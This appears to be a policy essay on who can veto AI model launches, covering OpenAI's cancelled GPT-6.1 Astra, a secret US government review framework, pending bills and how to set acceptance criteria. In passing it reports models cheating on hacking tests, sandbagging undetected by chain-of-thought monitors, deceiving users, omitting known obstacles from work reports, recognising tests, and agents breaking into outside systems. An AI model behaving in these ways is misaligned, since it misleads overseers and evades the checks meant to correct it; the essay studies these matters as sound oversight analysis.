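OpenAI had some good evidence. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

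The policy does not say whether 91.5 percent is enough. If each request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59 percent

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses automated filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the true risk could be much lower. Two competent reviewers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether to release the model.

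OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Paying customers and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the new model, Astra, was less likely than the older one, Sol, to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. The company stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

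Later in September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, according to Jackson.

The two Astra decisions can be reconciled, because a model that is very good at hacking but respects its limits may be safer to sell than one that lies and oversteps. On OpenAI's own evidence, GPT-6 Astra was the company's best-behaved model so far, and its successor behaved worse. But OpenAI's published threshold for hacking ability did not stop Astra's release, and the company held back the successor over behaviour for which it had no published threshold.

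### Was "worse than the last model" a rule?

The Preparedness Framework doesn't require a new model to be at least as honest or obedient as the previous one.

OpenAI may have had a private rule. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In describing its response, OpenAI mentioned stricter alignment thresholds, meaning higher standards for whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions, but gave no figures. Jain's remark about a "bar" would fit either a standard of that kind or a judgment that managers made after seeing the results.

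OpenAI's next release makes it unlikely that the company follows a simple rule for deciding which models to cancel. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", which appears to cover the omitted obstacles. If so, OpenAI released a model that was worse than its predecessor on one measure of deception, shortly after cancelling another model partly for deception.

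| Model | Compared with | Reported as worse on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ease of monitoring | Released in stages from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Earlier models | Deception; going beyond the task | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Leaving out known obstacles; evading monitors in some tests | Released 17 November |

The most plausible explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or worse in ways that OpenAI considered more serious. That would be a reasonable judgment, similar to those drug reviewers make. But a safety engineer who wants to stop the next model can't cite it as a precedent, because nobody outside the company knows what threshold OpenAI used.

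A rule against getting worse would also allow a misaligned model to launch if the model used for comparison was just as misaligned, and Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, steady scores could hide a decline, so he reads similar results as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

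Outsiders could check very little about GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site describes how deployed models perform, and its recent updates include a document for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for Astra. The public therefore has less detail about the failings of the model OpenAI considered too unsafe to release than about those of the models it released.

The FDA had a similar gap until it began publishing its refusal letters. OpenAI could close its own by publishing the cancelled model's test results. Readers could then compare them with GPT-6.2 Astra's results and judge whether the company had fixed the problem. Safety staff would also have a precedent to cite. Some details might help attackers, but the scores for deception and overstepping probably would not.

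### Mythos and the restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted the launch of its Claude Mythos Preview model to more than 40 partners instead of releasing it to the general public, according to the news site NCT. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas in June the US government forced it to withdraw two models.

Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model can exploit serious software flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). If the companies that maintain widely used software get such a model before criminals do, they can repair the flaws first. How much that helps depends on how fast they can work. Apple, for example, recently limited submissions to its programme that rewards people for reporting bugs because it was struggling with the volume.

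A restricted release resembles the FDA approving a drug for only some patients. The developer learns how the model behaves in real use. A safety reviewer may also find it easier to get a launch restricted than stopped, because the company still has something to sell and announce.

But the developer alone chooses who gets the model, and partners gain an advantage over everyone else. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* tells businesses that off-the-shelf models are deliberately kept a step behind what AI companies know their models can do. The restriction also becomes less useful once a rival sells a similar model to the public.

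Limiting access to carefully chosen partners works best when the main danger comes from the user. It would have worked less well for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can also harm an honest partner. A company has to improve such a model, supervise it closely or withhold it.

### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases, but it had not reviewed this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved it afterwards.

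Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's own directors heard about the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. They could not have vetoed a test they didn't know about. The joint board evidently had nothing like the quarantine lock that holds back a batch of medicine, and approval afterwards could not undo the test.

In the second dispute, the reviewers knew about the launch but had too little time. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish testing for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet the launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

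Nobody has shown that either episode caused serious harm, and a week of testing may have been enough for GPT-4o. But if a company fixes the launch date but not the tests, a reviewer who needs more time has to ask for a delay that will embarrass her colleagues. OpenAI handled this better in 2026, when it gave up the October date for GPT-6.1 Astra. The news came out the day before DevDay, the company's developer conference.

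### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model and finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some of his reasons are specific to OpenAI, whose agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations. After they accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently waited weeks before telling officials. More generally, he argues that every AI company gains from having the best model on the market. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also have strong reasons to release their own models despite safety concerns. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

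OpenAI did stop itself, giving up a major product just before its conference and publicly admitting that the product was deceptive. Some people will suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson considers this unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI must have known that.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the company's August pause a positive sign and argued that AI companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers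 would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems. Companies that need scarce researchers have a commercial reason to listen to them, though this incentive is a less reliable check than a legal duty.

The cancellation is evidence that an AI company can refuse a profitable launch, and critics who said this would never happen were wrong. But OpenAI lost less than it might appear, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra launched two and a half to seven weeks after its cancelled predecessor would have, depending on the October date planned for that launch. According to OpenAI figures reported in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's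 restraint would face a much harder test if the fix took a year and a rival was already selling something better.

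## The US government's unpublished review of frontier models

Since June 2026, the US government has helped decide when some frontier models reach the public. It has no licensing law for AI and has mostly asked companies to cooperate, but it once ordered a company to cut off foreign users at 90 minutes' notice. It refuses to publish its review rules, which are seven pages long.

### The June order and the export controls

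On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

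Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which is a separate step from public release. The developer and the government select these partners together. The order doesn't say who qualifies as a partner, how long the partners' head start lasts or when everyone else gets the model.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission. Just Security notes that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none.

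On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's account quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreigners from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all customers. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that this export power had never before been used on access to an AI model.

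An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards, and the government feared it would give ordinary users Fable's hacking abilities.

Commerce let a small group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. The models returned on 1 July. Fable had new safeguards that hand requests to a weaker model more often, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*.

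### A request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

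OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" and told staff it was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI therefore waited 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. Londoño complained in mid-July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

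OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market after that competitor declined a similar request. Few companies would have felt free to refuse after that, so the advisory request worked much like a veto.

### Seven pages that few people have read

The framework is dated 31 July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In early August officials presented the final text to companies at the White House, but Axios later reported that attendees could not scan or photograph it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

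People briefed at the meetings described the framework's contents to Axios, which published them in *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, they must keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict access to it and log who uses it.

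Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to the final product as possible. This is sensible because a review of an early version can miss a later change, as happened with MCAS. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, even though OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models, because their developers have no reason to volunteer. The exclusion also covers American open models, so the framework omits the one kind of release that a developer can't take back.

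Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By then a White House official had told reporters that the document was unclassified but that the administration would not "broadcast" it. On 30 October the government told the nonprofit that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. This appears to conflict with the official's remark, unless someone classified the document later.

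The list of withheld records includes 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September. The government was therefore clearing individual customers a month before it had a framework, and was still doing so well after the dispute over Fable had ended. It cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as its legal authority.

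The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. A month later, there was still no sign that the administration had published the framework's text.

### What an export control can stop

Export law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners, and violations carry civil and criminal penalties. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as an export too, which probably explains why the directive could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

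The directive therefore had a statute behind it, unlike the framework. But Congress wrote the export laws to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, and they don't cover whether a product is safe enough to sell. Unlike a company seeking approval for a drug, Anthropic had nothing specific to prove, and Commerce used its veto only after the models were already on sale.

This veto is also weaker against companies with better identity checks. The June directive removed Fable from the whole market only because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality. A company that checked every customer's passport could obey a similar order and keep selling the model to millions of Americans, including any criminals who want to hack a hospital.

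Export decisions are also difficult to challenge in court. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it is less likely to get a judge to examine the government's technical reasons than a drug company is after the FDA rejects its drug. Anthropic got its models back through private talks.

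### Who decides, and on what grounds

The public record answers only parts of the six questions.

| | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NSA director decides which models are covered; officials from several agencies review them | Who, if anyone, gives final clearance |
| Where does the power come from? | An executive order for the framework; export law for the June directive | The government's legal reasoning about the framework |
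| What is the criterion? | Secret tests of hacking ability help determine which models are covered | What a covered model must show to get clearance |
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer supplies the model and the government examines it | Which tests the government runs, and the results |
| How can someone override the decision? | A company can negotiate; the order gives it no right to sue | Whether a superior can overrule the reviewers, and whether anyone has |
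| What happens after release? | Commerce can impose export controls | When it would do so again |

The gap in the third row matters most. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark gives the government the basis for a mandatory system, because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the benchmark only identifies models that deserve a review, and a mandatory system also needs a standard for which safeguards are good enough to end that review.

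### The security case and the critics

As with the restriction of Mythos Preview in April, the security case is that defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get the model. The official who spoke to Axios in June said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which could happen within weeks. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and decides which to fix first. A short delay for repairs is easy to defend, and the government knows more than any AI company about its own systems' weak points.

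Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train models to do well on them. But Protect Democracy wants the government to publish the procedure, who takes part and how officials choose trusted partners, and says it isn't asking for the tests or the thresholds. It is much less obvious how publishing the information it wants would help an attacker.

The administration's formal position is still the June order's disclaimer that there is no licensing requirement and companies take part by choice. That is legally correct for the framework, but it poorly describes what happened to Anthropic, and Lutnick's reported wish to see GPT-5.6 "approved" sounds very much like licensing.

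Critics on the left and right agree on this. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". He warns that officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that they have done this, but under the current rules outsiders might never find out if they did. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

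Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but he thinks the current arrangement is worse because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and companies know what the law allows. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. As the title suggests, secrecy gives companies that have read the rules an advantage over smaller rivals, which can't plan for them.

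Some people also doubt the government's motives. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the directive was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The request to OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, is some evidence for the safety explanation. Because Commerce did not publish its reasons, outsiders have to guess at them from how it treated a competitor.

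Anthropic had the most cause to resent the directive, but it has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, Transformer reports. Dario Amodei also wants legislation. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions "unilaterally". Just Security suspects that large companies like official review partly because it keeps smaller competitors out. Still, the companies and many of their critics want Congress to set the terms.

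### What a statute would have to settle

A law would first have to define which models it covers. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate that number before training begins, but a company with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model under that limit. The NSA's benchmark measures ability directly, but only in hacking, and a company can't check the result for itself. Congress could combine the two, using computing power to decide who must submit a model and tests to decide what happens next.

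The law would also need a published standard. For example, a model might pass only if ten experts with two weeks of access couldn't get it to produce a working attack on a hospital network. The developer would know what it had to achieve, and the experts could keep their methods secret.

If the government refused to approve a model, it would have to give written reasons, with any classified details in a separate document for a judge. An appeal is harder to arrange in an emergency, and no court could have heard Anthropic's case in 90 minutes. Congress could let an emergency order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it.

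A deadline for ordinary reviews needs a rule for what happens when the government misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran late. The institute points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time. If a late review blocked the launch instead, an understaffed agency could delay a safe model for months. Either way, the reviewers need money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing budgets.

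### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI. According to BillTrack50, large ones would have to publish a plan for managing risk, undergo annual independent audits and release a report before deploying a new model. The very largest would also have licensed private organisations continually assess whether their plans adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The sponsors say in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* that these developers would have to report serious safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

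None of this requires developers to get the government's permission before launching a model. Section 8 of the bill would create a veto by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the power would cover development and internal use as well as deployment, and the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

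This would be a clear improvement on the June directive. The secretary would have to identify a danger, and an order could cover American users and a model that had never left the company. But "imminent catastrophic risk" would be hard to show for a model whose dangers nobody has measured yet. An official facing a frontier AI company might hesitate, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

The 2025 Senate bill is tougher in one respect, because it would ban the deployment of any covered system whose developer refused to join a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. However, Legisletter describes a requirement to take part and hand over what the government requests, not a requirement to pass. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and a recent AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

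### Are model weights speech?

When a law forbids people to publish something without official permission, American courts call it a prior restraint and rarely allow it. They could therefore strike down an AI licensing law if they decide that a model's weights are speech under the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while model weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Another article in Lawfare, a legal publication, replies that language models are built from human expression and have a claim to the strongest First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, arguing that a chatbot's preference for Paul over the other Beatles doesn't express any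 human's message, but that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein's argument seems more convincing for a law aimed at hacking, since nobody can read a file of weights and learn what its developer thinks. But the courts have not settled this, and the closest precedent supports the opposite view. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. The case also concerned code that programmers can read, unlike weights.

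Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The court held that a state could require approval of films only if the censor decided quickly and went to court to justify a ban, and a judge ruled promptly. Short deadlines and fast appeals would therefore make an AI law fairer to companies and more likely to survive a court challenge.

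The reason for a refusal also matters. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers has little to do with opinions. Conner worries that officials could privately demand changes to what a model says about politics before approving its release, and a court would find such a demand much harder to accept if it ever learned of it.

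## Whether a launch veto can work without agreed acceptance criteria

OpenAI and the US government have both stopped or delayed models, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed and the government keeps its review framework secret. A veto is therefore possible without agreed criteria, but it is much less certain that such a veto would hold when the reviewer and the person in charge disagree.

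### Why a veto seems to need a criterion

Suppose a safety reviewer can veto a launch, but her company has no written standard for how honest its models must be. She objects that the new model hides its mistakes too often. When the head of product asks how often is too often, she has no figure to give. She now has to prove that the model is dangerous, while the people who want to launch it only have to raise doubts about her evidence. NRC staff were in this position at Davis-Besse. They had no agreed test for ordering a shutdown, and senior officials never issued the order.

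Her refusal will also look personal. If she approved a similar model in the spring, some colleagues will decide that she dislikes the product team or has become too fearful. Governments face the same suspicion. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, people wondered whether officials were retaliating against the company.

Developers can't prepare for a safety review unless they know its criteria. A drug company that knows its primary endpoint can design a trial around it years ahead. An AI company that knows only that its model must be "safe" has to guess whether to spend the next three months on filters against hacking or on the model's honesty, and may learn at the launch meeting that it guessed wrong.

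Without agreed criteria, the decision is also hard to audit. An auditor can compare a test result with a limit, but if there is no limit, she can mostly just check whether the reviewer considered the evidence and was sincere. This makes it hard to fault a reviewer who approves everything or one who refuses for bad reasons. Outsiders can examine the reasoning if they get enough access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so readers have to trust METR's account of it.

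AI companies have their own reason to want criteria. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and in the same passage warns against overly broad regulatory power. Those two aims conflict unless somebody defines "significant", because an official who can decide what the word means in each case has very broad power.

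### Why some judgment has to remain

People can write criteria only for the hazards they have thought of. The 737 MAX met the one-in-a-billion rule on paper, and contaminated valsartan tablets passed every test in their specification. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a new model can have abilities that its developer didn't plan. OpenAI makes a similar point about safety cases, saying that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

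Companies can also cheat on a fixed test, as Volkswagen did for years. American emissions rules, unlike the road-safety ones, require approval before a car goes on sale. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory test because their software recognised it and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses.

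According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted the deception only after federal and California regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. If a pass in the laboratory had entitled the company to approval, the regulators would have had much less leverage. But they based their refusal on a specific result that the company couldn't explain, rather than on instinct.

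Thalidomide is an even better example of a veto that worked without an exact criterion. Frances Kelsey's safety standard was about as vague as the NRC's at Davis-Besse, but the drug company had to satisfy her, while the NRC had to justify a shutdown. The different outcomes suggest that who has the burden of proof when safety is uncertain matters more than how precise the criterion is.

An agreed criterion helps reviewers more against a superior who overrules them than against the applicant. Peter Marks approved Elevidys over the objections of FDA reviewers, even though it had missed its trial target. Without that target, he could have presented the approval as an ordinary difference of opinion.

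A veto can work with incomplete criteria if the product stays off the market until someone approves it. It is much weaker if the launch goes ahead by default, because the reviewer needs a strong case to stop it and has no agreed way to make one.

### Four kinds of criterion

The most ambitious criterion is a numerical limit on risk. A company might promise that the chance of its model contributing to an attack with more than 50 deaths will stay below one in 100,000 a year. People could compare that risk with other dangers and add up the risks from several models. But aviation engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of parts, and a language model has no parts with known failure rates. The estimate would depend mostly on experts' guesses about criminals, so the limit could seem more precise than the estimate really is. xAI's limit on answers to restricted requests is easier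 to measure, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless answer from a catastrophic one.

A capability threshold lets testers look for a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, without having to predict what criminals will do. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is an example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI among twelve developers with published safety policies. The threshold does not settle how good the safeguards have to be, which was the unanswered question about GPT-6 Astra. It can also miss a model that has ordinary abilities but a tendency to deceive people.

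Another approach is to require a new model to be no riskier than the previous one or a rival's. This is attractive when nobody can measure the absolute risk, because a flaw in the tests may affect both models equally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. OpenAI's own framework lets it skip a six-monthly update to a model's safety report on that basis.

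A comparison is only as good as the model at the other end of it. Small declines can also add up. Suppose each release may be up to 5 percent worse than the last, because the tests can't detect a smaller difference. After ten releases, the model could be 63 percent worse:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Drug statisticians use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem, which can occur when regulators approve a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the one before. Comparing every new AI model with the same early one would prevent this gradual decline, though the early model may become a poor guide as people find new uses for AI. Comparing a model with a rival's, as in OpenAI's clause on competitors, can let the least careful company set the standard.

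The last kind of criterion is a completed procedure. A company might have to let outside experts attack the model for two weeks, respond to everything they find and record the decision. An auditor can check each step, and the experts may discover a hazard that nobody had listed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses such procedures at 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. But a company could complete every step, find a serious hazard and launch the model anyway. It also has a reason to rush each step, as staff said happened with GPT-4o.

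These criteria miss different problems, so a company could reasonably use several. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed a comparison with earlier models on deception, although no published capability threshold ruled out its launch.

### What a clean test record can prove

When the criterion is a failure rate, testing can sometimes show that a model meets it. Suppose testers run a model n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

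(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death may still have a true death rate as high as one in 100.

AI developers have an advantage over surgeons and aircraft manufacturers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The last column of the table assumes that each trial is a one-hour task and that the company runs 10,000 copies day and night.

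| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time on 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | About 12 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 34 years |

A company can therefore test for a failure rate of one in 1,000 in an afternoon, and for one in a million if it is willing to pay for it. Whether either rate is low enough depends on how many requests the model handles and how much harm a failure does. A model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million would fail about 100 times a day, which might be tolerable if each failure is a wrong recipe but not if it is instructions for making a nerve agent.

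Someone also has to judge whether each trial was a failure. At one minute each, 3 million trials would take one person about 25 working years, so the company would have to use another AI model to judge them. If that model missed half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, it has a new model and should in principle start counting again. Repeated attempts bring a further risk. Suppose a company tests ten versions in turn, each of which fails once in 1,000 trials on average, when the rule demands fewer. Each has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one of them passes by luck is:

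1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing software to aviation's strictest level would take impossibly long. Running several separately written versions together would not solve the problem, because proving that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

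Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that adding other evidence, such as a careful development process, could justify a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

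The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Testers might send a model 3,000 requests for help with hacking and get 3,000 refusals. But a criminal can try hundreds of wordings, find one that works and share it with thousands of people, which makes the average failure rate in the tests a very poor guide to the harm. The testers' requests may not be independent either, since 100 rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 100.

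The most serious problem is that a model may recognise tests and behave better in them. If it recognised 2,700 of 3,000 trials, only the other 300 would show how it normally behaves, and the upper bound would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognised all of them, testers would learn almost nothing about its behaviour in use. Testers don't know what share of trials a model recognises, and they can't find out by running more trials of the same kind. This is already a practical difficulty, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

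### Safety cases when the numbers run out

A reviewer can still judge evidence of this kind if the company explains how the pieces together support its claim, which is the purpose of a safety case. Suppose a company claims that its model won't enable criminals to break into a hospital's network. It might divide this into three smaller claims: filters stop most requests for such help, monitors catch most of the rest in time, and whatever gets past both is too fragmentary for criminals to complete an attack.

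The company can support the first claim with test results and the second with an exercise in which hired attackers try to avoid detection. The third rests largely on the opinion of hacking experts. The reviewer doesn't have to combine this evidence into one probability. She might object that the filters and monitors use the same AI model to read requests, so a disguised request that gets past one could get past both. Her objection is a judgment, but she can defend it and the company knows what to fix.

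*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the main arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it is becoming unavailable. OpenAI can hardly make that argument about hacking now that it has rated a model's hacking ability Critical.

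A safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A company that sets out to prove its model safe may well stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who also work on AI safety, worry that developers could present one compelling case and then stop testing.

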